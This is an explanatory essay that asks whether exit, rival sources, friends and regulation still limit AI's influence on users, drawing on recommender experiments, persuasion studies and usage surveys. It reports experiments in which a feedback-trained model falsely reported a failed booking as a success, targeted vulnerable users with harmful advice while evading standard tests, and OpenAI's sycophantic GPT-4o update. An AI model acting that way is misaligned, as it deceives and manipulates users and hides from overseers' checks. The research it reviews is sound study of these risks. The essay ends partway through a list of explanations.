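# Do exit, competing sources, social ties and regulation still limit AI's influence on its users when AI carries most information?

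## The argument from outside checks and the worry about AI

Recommender systems pick the posts, videos and products that people see online, and AI assistants answer questions, give advice, write and act for their users. Both can shape their users, which means causing a lasting change in a user's beliefs, preferences or habits, whether or not anyone intended it. A common reply to concern about shaping is that it stays small because users can leave the service, consult other sources, talk to other people and rely on the law. Each of these is an outside check, meaning an influence on the user or the provider that the AI system does not control and that can limit or reverse shaping. It is less clear how well these checks would work if assistants came to carry most of the information, advice and messages that reach a person.

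Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a voter in Texas might tell ChatGPT that the cost of living matters most and ask whom to support for the Senate. For the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers sent this question and others like it through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states. They sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale without knowing the setting. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point. Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers told the user how to vote, and the tilt seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. These figures are preliminary, and they describe ChatGPT's answers,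 not any change in the voters.

Suppose the Texan leans Republican and gets an answer that tilts slightly that way. Four things could still correct it. The Texan might switch to a rival assistant or stop asking assistants about politics. They might read a newspaper's comparison of the candidates. A friend who votes the other way might bring up whatever the answer played down. Or a regulator might make the provider, the company that runs the assistant, test for such slants and remove them. Much of the appeal of outside checks is that they don't require the assistant to be neutral.

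### Shaping without intent

User feedback is one route to shaping. A feedback-optimized system is one that its provider adjusts to raise some signal from users, such as clicks, time spent, ratings or approval. The signal records whether users responded, but usually not how the system affected them in the process.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, set this out in a simple model. A user's preferences at time t are a vector u_t, the item the user picks is a vector x_t, and engagement is their inner product, u_t · x_t. A recommender can raise total engagement by finding items that fit u_t, or by showing items that gradually move u_t toward tastes that are easier to serve, perhaps because more content exists for them. Both count equally toward the score. In the simulation, a recommender that learned by trial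 and error to maximize long-run engagement drove users' preferences toward a single point, and a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The users were simulated, however, and Carroll and colleagues noted that no one had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

Assistants can learn from ratings in much the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), researchers repeatedly retrained a safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a flight booking failed, the model learned to report success, because users who heard about the error rated it badly. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward that. Even when only 2% of users would do so, the model identified them from cues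 in their background and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Other language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to be gullible. The experiment therefore shows that training on ratings can produce this behavior, but gives little evidence of how often it does so in real products.

A milder case occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and, among other changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked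 it, and the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, after watching early usage and user feedback. The episode supports the concern about incentives, but it also fits the view that bad behavior gets corrected quickly, at least when it is crude enough to notice.

### The limited-effects tradition

The argument from outside checks is older than AI. In the early twentieth century, film, radio and wartime propaganda led many people to fear that mass media could inject opinions into a passive public, a view that later writers called the hypodermic needle model. Some historians suspect that these writers made the earlier view cruder than it had been. From the 1940s, researchers who followed voters through election campaigns found that far more people kept their existing opinions than were converted. The ratio was about ten to one among people exposed to the 1940 presidential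 campaign in Erie County, Ohio, and nine to one in a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York.

Joseph Klapper, a media researcher at Columbia University, generalized these results in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957). He argued that media ordinarily work through "mediating factors", which make them more likely to reinforce what people already think than to change it. People choose and interpret messages to suit their existing views. They belong to groups that share those views and discourage dissent. Respected members of these groups also influence how the others interpret a message, an idea known as the two-step flow of communication. Commercial media need huge audiences, so they keep to what those audiences accept.

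By 1963, when Klapper addressed public opinion researchers in *Mass Communication Research*, the field's standard answer was that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover". Klapper was then directing social research at the broadcaster CBS, which had an obvious interest in that answer, though the election studies behind it came from academics. Klapper's 1960 book made this view famous, but according to Papacharissi's *Uses and Gratifications*, it left room for indirect, long-term and complex effects.

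The original theory was also conditional, which people who cite it for reassurance tend to leave out. Klapper held that media do change people when the mediating factors are inoperative or push toward change. In one set of experiments, messages that went against a group's norms had more success with members who placed little value on belonging to it. In another, some members learned through group discussion that they had misjudged their own group's racial attitudes, and most of them then moved toward the real norm, which the message also favored. Klapper thought persuasion was close to guaranteed under "monopoly propaganda", which nobody opposes, because the media and nearly everything around them push the same way. Klapper also warned in the same article against "blindly minimizing" what mass media can do.

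### The reply and the worry

Applied to recommender feeds and assistants, the reply has three premises:

1. The shaping that researchers have measured in ordinary life is small.
2. It is small because outside checks limit it.
3. Those checks will persist as people use AI more and as AI becomes more capable.

If all three hold, today's evidence gives no reason to expect large shaping later.

The first premise has some support from assistants as well as from older media. The Texan's answer tilted only a little. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for cases that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships. But they examined single conversations,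 and shaping is a lasting change. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that a series of individually acceptable answers can still change a person a great deal, for example by repeatedly reassuring someone that other people cannot be trusted. They offer this as a possibility to investigate and do not claim to have observed it.

Premise 2 is a causal claim, and its defenders usually understate how much depends on it. Klapper's mediating factors include friends and rival messages, which are outside checks, but also a person's own settled opinions, which are not. If settled opinions are the main reason shaping is small, it might stay small even without outside checks, and the reply's conclusion would still hold, though for a different reason. If the checks are the main reason, the conclusion depends on their continuing to work. Someone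 who credits them with keeping shaping small today therefore has the most reason to care whether they last.

People who worry about AI accept the first two premises but dispute the third. Every check reaches the user or the provider through some channel. To leave an assistant, a user has to learn that something is wrong with it and that a better one exists. A newspaper's comparison can correct an error only if the reader sees it, and a friend's objection has to come up in conversation. Regulators need complaints, research and tests that reveal the problem. In AI mediation, an AI system selects, summarizes or rewrites information, advice or messages before a person sees them. If AI mediation spreads to these channels, the system that needs correcting also handles the information that could correct it.

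Two of the channels show early signs of this. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared AI and traditional search in a collection of 2.8 million results from 2024 and 2025, and found that the AI results varied less in every category of information. Less variety gives readers fewer chances to encounter disagreement, though it does not necessarily mean more error. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that as AI companions take up a larger share of a person's relationships, other people influence that person less and AI systems, including the companions of their friends, influence them more. The paper describes where this trend would lead but does not measure how far it has gone.

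Growing AI capability also gives reason to doubt the third premise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes AI's advantage mainly to the volume of information it delivers in a conversation. One implication for competing sources is that if both sides of a dispute use the best available AI to make their case, the companies that build and control it gain leverage over the dispute, even when both sides have equal access. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) contrasts AI assistants with books, news media and search engines. An assistant responds socially and adapts its delivery to the individual, which may give it more influence than those sources had.

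In Klapper's account of monopoly, propaganda could go unopposed only if it favored views that already had wide approval, since otherwise somebody would oppose it. Heavy AI mediation could create a new situation, in which opponents publish but rarely reach the user. Whether anything close to this will happen depends on how much of each channel AI takes over, which the argument does not establish.

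### Three ways a check can fail

"The checks are weakening" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. A check may be absent, as when the Texan has no friend who votes differently or no law covers slanted answers. It may also exist but go unused, as when the voter stops reading a good local newspaper because the assistant's summary seems sufficient. In that case, counting the available newspapers or rival assistants is misleading, because their effect as a check depends on how often people turn to them and how hard it is to do so.

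The remaining possibility is that people use a check the AI has already influenced. A voter might ask a friend, who repeats what the same assistant said an hour earlier. This failure is the hardest to detect because, in a survey, it would look like a healthy conversation between two people. Regulators could face a similar problem. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the manipulative models often scored little worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so an official who relied on those tests would have seen no cause for concern.

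Klapper's two conditions for media-driven change roughly match these failures. Absent and unused checks are mediating factors that no longer work, while an influenced check pushes in the same direction as the message. But the groups in Klapper's examples had their own norms, which happened to agree with the message, whereas here the assistant would be helping to produce the agreement.

A check that AI has influenced can still do some good. In the audit by the Center for Information Technology Policy, answers leaned toward each user's own party. A Democratic friend with memory switched on would, on average, have received answers leaning the other way, and might well have raised the points missing from the Texan's answer. The check fails most completely when both people receive the same slant. Two friends from the same party would tend to, and everyone would if a provider's system had one bias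 for all its users.

### Harmful shaping and good influence

Changing what people believe is not always bad. Advice is supposed to change beliefs, as Li and colleagues point out, and a voter who learns that they had a candidate's record wrong has changed for the better. Sharma and colleagues offer a more exact standard, under which an interaction disempowers people to the extent that it makes their beliefs about reality less accurate, their value judgments less authentically their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above protection when they do not really hold that view, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. Changed behavior, deference and lost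 skills do not count as harm in themselves, since someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less in charge of their life.

Persuasion that the user would endorse is also harmless, but endorsement is hard to test. Approval in the moment is a poor guide. Conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as potentially disempowering received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, and some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it. Approval long afterward is also unreliable, because a system that changed someone's values has also changed the standard by which they judge the result. Carroll and colleagues try to avoid this problem by comparing users' preferences with those they would have developed under a recommender that picked items at random. This gives a usable baseline but flags some harmless changes. A reasonable working standard is that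 shaping is harmful when it leaves beliefs less accurate, or when the user would have rejected the change beforehand if they had understood how it would happen.

Outside checks do not apply any such standard. In the experiments that Klapper reviewed, group norms led people to reject unwelcome messages, and that mechanism can work whether or not the message is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists benefits of AI in the same channels where the worry arises, including clearer explanations of medicine and public health and more constructive discussion of divisive topics. A skeptical friend can talk the Texan out of a slanted claim about a Senate candidate or out of sound advice about a vaccine. If the checks weaken, slanted claims and sound advice both gain influence, and the outcome depends more on what the assistant tells people and what its provider trains it to do.

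## How much information AI now carries

The worry that outside checks may no longer limit AI's influence depends on people widely getting their information through AI. In 2026 this was common in some areas of life and rare in others. Surveys probably undercount it, because people do not always notice when AI has selected or written what they read.

### Degrees of AI mediation

AI can come between a person and a piece of information in several ways. For the Texan choosing a Senate candidate, it could do any of these:

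- Find a source. A search engine puts a newspaper's comparison of the candidates at the top of its results, and the voter opens and reads it.
- Summarize a source. The voter reads four lines condensed from the comparison, with a link underneath.
- Answer without a source. An assistant describes the candidates' positions in its own words, and the voter has no article to open.
- Give personal advice. The assistant compares the candidates with what the voter has told it about their life and priorities.
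- Write to other people. It drafts the voter's message to a friend about the race.
- Act for the user. It signs the voter up to a campaign's mailing list or makes a donation.

The voter sees less of the original material as AI moves from finding sources to summarizing them to answering questions directly. A search engine that ranks pages badly still shows the newspaper's own words. A summary can drop an important qualification, but a suspicious reader can follow the link. If the assistant gives only an answer, the voter has to suspect a problem and then find something to compare it with. Advice is even harder to compare, because a friend with different priorities would get different advice. When the assistant writes or acts for the user, it also affects other people and the world outside the conversation, sometimes before the user has looked closely at what it did.

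These degrees are not a scale of danger. Drafting a thank-you note matters less than deciding which newspaper a million people see first.

### Belief offloading

A person can read an AI answer, doubt it and forget it, in which case it has shaped nothing. *Belief offloading* is a name for what happens when the answer sticks. As *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* defines it, people offload a belief when they use something outside themselves to form, maintain or revise it. For a person, an AI system and some proposition *p*, the paper sets three conditions:

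1. Dependence: the person comes to believe *p* at least partly because of how the system framed, combined or recommended it.
2. Commitment: the person reasons from *p* or acts as if it were true.
3. Sustained conformity: the person's later thinking and actions stay in line with what the system originally told them.

The formal definition requires all three, but the paper later allows that the first two may be enough and treats the third as the stage when the belief becomes stable. Requiring all three is closer to shaping, because the belief then has to last.

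The paper contrasts this with ordinary lookup, using the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who needs a grocery store. In one version, the newcomer asks an assistant which nearby store has good prices and quality. The assistant says that Waitrose is closest but more expensive than ALDI, and the newcomer picks ALDI. The assistant has saved them some searching, but they still made the decision. In the other version, the newcomer asks only where to shop, goes to Waitrose as told, and keeps shopping there. Over the following months they come to see themselves as a Waitrose sort of person, although their own values would have led them to ALDI.

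In a second example, someone asks only for help wording a complaint to their partner. The assistant drafts it and adds that the partner has been inconsiderate. The user starts an argument on that basis and afterwards treats the partner as someone who does not respect them. According to the paper, a user can depend on AI in this way without being aware of it, and can feel that they reached the view alone.

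Relying on AI differs less from consulting a reference work than the grocery example suggests. People have long taken whole beliefs from encyclopedias, doctors and priests, and the paper's own definition lets tools, other people and institutions play the same role as AI. The paper argues that AI is special because it generates or frames claims that the user would not have produced independently, but a good encyclopedia article does that too. Two practical differences are more convincing: an encyclopedia gives every reader the same article, so one who finds an error can warn the rest, and it doesn't offer opinions about a reader's partner.

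The paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often offloading happens. Surveys do not measure this either, because they count people who use AI for some purpose, many of whom may check what they read or ignore it.

### News

News is the domain with the best measurements, and people report getting little of it from AI. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 5,166 adults between August 24 and 30, 2026, for its *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), asking how often they got news from each of several platforms. For AI chatbots, 3% answered often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The share answering often or sometimes was 15%, up from 9% in 2025. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, found that 19% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, including 4% who did so often.

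Pew also asked which platform people preferred for news, and 1% chose chatbots, compared with 28% for television and 21% for news websites or apps. People may not get most of their news from the platform they prefer, but such a low figure makes it unlikely that a large group relies on chatbots for news.

At least occasional use was most common among people aged 30 to 49, at 20%, compared with 17% among those aged 18 to 29, 14% among those aged 50 to 64 and 8% among older people. Rates were similar for Republicans (16%) and Democrats (14%).

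Even 15% overstates how much news chatbots carry, because it measures reach, the share of people who use a source at all. The concern is attention share, the fraction of a person's information intake that comes from one source, averaged over the population. Suppose, generously, that the 3% of people who often get news from chatbots get half their news there, and the 12% who sometimes do get a tenth. The average share would then be 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 2.7%, divided among several competing chatbots. The half and the tenth are invented, but no plausible values would bring the average near a majority.

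Use of other digital sources did not fall as chatbot use grew. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults who got news at least sometimes from news websites or apps was nearly unchanged, at 65% and then 66%. The share rose from 53% to 59% for social media and from 63% to 70% for search. So far people seem to have added chatbots to their other sources, though these figures don't measure whether they now read less from each one.

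### Elections

The results of two 2026 polls seem to conflict on how many Americans turn to chatbots for election information. In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, 8% said they were using chatbots for information related to the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In a May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered voters, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots (caucusai, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*).

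Both figures can be right because the polls measured different things. Pew's 8% were already using chatbots in mid-October, while the 15% in the May poll only planned to use them. Someone who meant to look up the ballot questions the night before voting could be in the May figure but not in Pew's. People also tend to plan more than they do, so 15% probably overstates the eventual share of users. The May poll covered only registered voters and asked about political information in general, so the two figures might differ even if everyone followed their plans.

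Neither figure includes people who encounter AI only through a search engine. The May poll found that a much larger share of voters was likely to come across election information from AI that way.

The AI users Pew surveyed mostly wanted to learn about the candidates or check facts. These uses are closer to answering questions than to giving personal advice, so the slanted voting advice discussed earlier would have reached only some of these users.

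### Search, health and personal advice

AI reaches more US adults through search than through chatbots. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% used chatbots and 60% read AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its links (Southern, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*). At least 11% of adults therefore read AI summaries but use no chatbot.

Polls about where people get their news can miss this hidden use. In a 2025 Pew poll covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% of adults said they turned first to a chatbot for breaking news, and 28% said they turned first to a search engine. Some of that 28% would have seen an AI summary in their search results. A person can truthfully say they never get news from chatbots and still read AI-written accounts of the news every week.

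People may also not think of search as AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% of respondents named chatbots and only 3% named search engines. This suggests that questions about "using AI" will miss some use of AI through search, though respondents may still have known that search engines use it.

How much the summaries matter is harder to judge, because Pew's 60% doesn't measure how many searches produced a summary, how many concerned news, or how carefully people read the result. In Pew Research Center's *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*, 20% called AI summaries extremely or very useful and 52% called them only somewhat useful. Readers can still click through to the sources, but Google users click on links less often when a summary appears (Lieb, 2025, *Google users are less likely to click on links*).

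Americans use chatbots more for health than for news. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a quarter of Americans said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Others use them to learn about lab results or treatments. Users who describe their symptoms and ask what is wrong are getting personal advice, or something very close to it. The comparison with news is loose, because someone who has asked about a rash twice may count as a health user, while someone who has used a chatbot for news twice would probably count as using it "rarely". Nearly all health users found the information helpful, but people can find wrong advice helpful, at least for a while.

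Emotional support is a less common use of chatbots. In Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten adults reported using them for it, and fewer for companionship. But no newspaper or public record could correct the personal advice an assistant gives in these conversations. If it tells someone that their sister is being unfair, only people who know the sister can disagree.

Surveys provide less information about how people use AI to write and take actions. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that 42% of employed adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% to complete tasks at work. The second figure could include both messages to clients and spreadsheets that nobody else reads.

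### How far each domain is from the worry

The checks would weaken as feared only if people usually accepted AI's answers and advice without looking further, and did so in most of the places where they would otherwise encounter a correction. Helping people find sources would not be enough. A chatbot that answers all of a patient's health questions still has limited influence if the patient sees a doctor who disagrees with it.

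| Domain | What AI mostly does now | What the worry would still need |
|---|---|---|
| News | Answers and summarizes, for a minority | Chatbots or AI summaries replacing other sources for most people |
| Elections | Answers factual questions, for a small minority | Many more users, and voters who ask for advice and follow it without checking |
| Search | Summarizes, for a majority | Readers who routinely stop at the summary |
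| Health | Gives personal advice, for about a quarter of adults | Patients who follow the advice instead of seeing a clinician |
| Emotional support | Gives personal advice, for about a tenth of adults | Many more users, and fewer conversations with friends and family |
| Writing and acting | Unclear from these surveys | Wide use, and users who rarely review the results |

Search comes closest to AI carrying most information in terms of reach, and health and emotional support come closest in the kind of mediation. No domain clearly has both. News, which comes up most often in arguments about AI and democracy, is far from that point unless search summaries matter much more than the surveys can detect.

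The distance could shrink quickly. If the share of adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes keeps rising by six points a year, it will reach half in 2032. If it keeps growing by two thirds a year, as it did from 2025 to 2026, it will reach half around the end of 2028. Two measurements are too few to tell which path is more likely. Even if half of adults sometimes got news from chatbots, chatbots would still carry far less than half of all news. All these figures are for the United States, and other countries may be further along or behind.

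National averages also describe the heaviest users poorly. According to Pew Research Center, about a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily, and 4%, or roughly ten million people, use them almost constantly. Some of these constant users are probably programmers who read the news elsewhere and talk to plenty of colleagues. Others may already get most of their information and advice from an assistant. Whether outside checks still protect them depends on what else they read, whom they talk to, and how easily they could stop using the assistant.

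## Whether outside checks explain why platform effects look small

Field experiments on social media test fairly well whether platforms have only a small influence on users in ordinary life, at least on their political opinions. They provide much less evidence that outside checks keep that influence small, because nearly all of them changed only what people saw on a platform.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

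Around the 2020 US presidential election, academic researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to alter the feeds of consenting users for about three months and survey their political views. Meta's involvement is a reason for suspicion, but according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the company could reject a study only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds and could not censor the findings.

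In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced Meta's algorithmically ranked feed with a chronological one for some users. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less incivility. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues, or affective polarization (dislike of the other party relative to one's own).

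*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw far less political news and knew less about the news as a result, so three months was long enough for a feed to affect what people knew. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

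*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing an outside check. It reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users in which the treated group was shown fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The treated group got 36% of its content from like-minded sources and 28% from sources on the other side, compared with 54% and 21% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

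In effect, these users got more of a competing source, and it changed nothing that the surveys could detect. This is some evidence against the claim that competing sources limit how much a platform shapes its users, since more of them should then have made some difference. One reasonable reply is that these users already heard the other side from television, friends and the rest of the internet, so a little more of it on Facebook hardly mattered. But if that is right, we can't learn from the experiment what would happen to someone who heard the other side nowhere else.

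### Experiments on X

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes in attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of US users in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. The experiment lasted ten days, with altered feeds for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

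People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with margins of error that only just exclude zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes with three years or more of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility, but the changes look large by that measure partly because the hostility has grown slowly.

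Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 US users over about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X then let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could observe people switching in each direction. Among those who started with the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right:

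- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Among those who started with the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

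Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by whom people followed. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Users who later switch to a chronological feed still see posts from the accounts they follow, so the algorithm continues to influence them after it is turned off. This could also explain why Meta's users did not change when they lost their algorithmic feeds. The explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and that group had only about 1,200 participants.

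Whether platform effects look small also depends on what counts as small. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions about policy and current events, the effect of switching the algorithm on was 0.12 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could only just rule out effects of that size on Facebook. Many social scientists would call 0.12 small, but it came with a seven-point drop in favorable views of a wartime leader.

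A longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. It tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. The algorithms promoted content such as reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together they reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge or on empathy toward the other side.

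The claim that platforms shape their users' views only slightly is therefore well supported for party loyalty and reasonably well supported for hostility between parties, which moved by a couple of degrees at most. It is less well supported for opinions about current events, at least when people are new to an algorithm.

### Conversations with persuasive AI

Feeds mostly select what other people have written, whereas an assistant can argue with the user directly. In large experiments, AI models that tried to persuade people had much bigger immediate effects than any of the changes to feeds.

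Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 UK adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Participants in the main treatment groups then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the chat moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position, which could mean that nearly everyone moved a little or that some people moved a lot.

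Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made the models more persuasive:

- Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points, under a basic instruction to be persuasive, to 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values did less well.
- Post-training, the later stage of training in which developers adjust how a model behaves, mattered a great deal. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.
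- Larger models did better, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power.
- Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points.

The weak result for tailoring is limited reassurance about assistants that know their users well. The models had only the participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, a few demographic and political details. An assistant can learn far more than that in a year of conversations.

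Greater persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. The number of claims predicted persuasion, and telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

Opinions about candidates appear harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a ballot measure in Massachusetts. In the US experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her (Bailey and Torres 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). That is well below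 the average for policy issues in the UK, perhaps because Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, but it is still more than researchers usually find for political advertising.

These effects fade, but not completely. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. In the UK study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In it, AI models competed with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

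AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects from using AI conversations to get UK adults to sign real petitions and donate money. One part of the research compared the AI with professional fundraisers, and people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to the AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When people got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

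### From a paid conversation to daily life

These numbers almost certainly overstate what one conversation with an ordinary assistant does to public opinion. Participants agreed to discuss politics because researchers paid them, and most people would not choose to spend nine minutes that way. Payment does not fully explain why they kept talking, since participants in the UK study could stop after two exchanges without losing money and on average continued for seven. It mainly got them to start the conversation, which a campaign would have to do without paying people.

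The models also had instructions to persuade, unlike a typical assistant, and no opponent replied. In a real election, each candidate's campaign faces the other's, and if both use AI of similar quality, their effects should partly cancel out.

Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the measured effects. Some people may have gone along with what they thought the researchers wanted, while others may have been more guarded than they would be with an assistant they trust.

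A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. In Pew's October survey, 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information. If each of them had one conversation as persuasive as those in the contest with human experts, and all the chatbots pushed in the same direction, average opinion among all adults would move by 0.08 × 12.9, or about 1 point, immediately afterwards. Several months later, the remaining shift would be 0.08 × 1.9, or about 0.15 points. Both estimates are generous, because most of these users wanted information, not advice.

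But the calculation assumes one conversation per person, and some people talk to an assistant every day. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points. No one has shown that the effects add up this way, and they might not, since the tenth conversation would repeat much of the first. Whether they do is probably the most important open question about heavy users.

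During the chat, one AI system supplied all the information and nobody argued against it, so the experiments resemble the future people worry about more than they resemble today. Participants then returned to their usual news and friends, and most of the effect disappeared. Outside checks might have caused this, or participants might have forgotten the arguments. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not control what participants heard in the months after the chat.

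### The skeptics' case

Many political scientists doubt that AI will change public opinion much. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform how they relate to politics. It predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting, large-scale changes in opinion will remain difficult to achieve. The communication researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make a similar case about elections. They argue that voters already had far more political content than they had time for, so cheaper content adds little, and that votes depend heavily on loyalties formed long before the campaign.

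Much of the evidence above fits this view. In the study by Nyhan and colleagues, news made up only 6.7% of what the median US Facebook user saw, and political content 6.9%. Even the AI that beat champion debaters had lost about six sevenths of its effect at the later follow-up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes the caveat that how many people a message reaches usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, so a mediocre persuader that reaches many people can have more influence than an excellent one that reaches few.

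People on the other side of the debate tend to stress how little AI persuasion costs. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, imagines a local candidate whose AI system discusses housing policy with voters on social media, running from a single laptop at almost no expense. The system could work around the clock and adjust its argument for a voter who cares more about schools than transit. Skeptics can accept this and still ask why the voter would reply. The dispute is therefore more about whether people will give AI their attention than about how persuasive it can be.

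The skeptics currently have the stronger case on elections. Their case is weaker when people bring their own questions to an AI assistant, because someone who ignores political messages may still pay close attention to an answer about a lump in their neck or a quarrel with their sister.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also makes an exception for governments that control the development of AI and could build their preferred narratives into it. A government with that much control may also control the news media, which would make competing sources scarce. So the skeptics' confidence seems to depend partly on conditions that such a government could remove.

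### What a small effect proves

A small platform effect is good news whatever its cause, but it is ambiguous evidence about the future. At least six explanations could account for it, and they lead to different expectations about a world in which AI carries most information.

- Outside checks. People hear other sources and talk to friends, who correct or drown out what a feed or an assistant tells them. Nyhan and colleagues suggest something close to this when they point out that social media is a small part of most people's information diet. If this is the main explanation, shaping should grow as the checks weaken.
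- Weak messages. Most posts in a feed are not trying to persuade anyone of anything political. In the contest with human experts, ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points and the AI by about 14 in the same setting, so the quality of the persuader clearly matters. On this explanation shaping could grow even if every check stayed in place.
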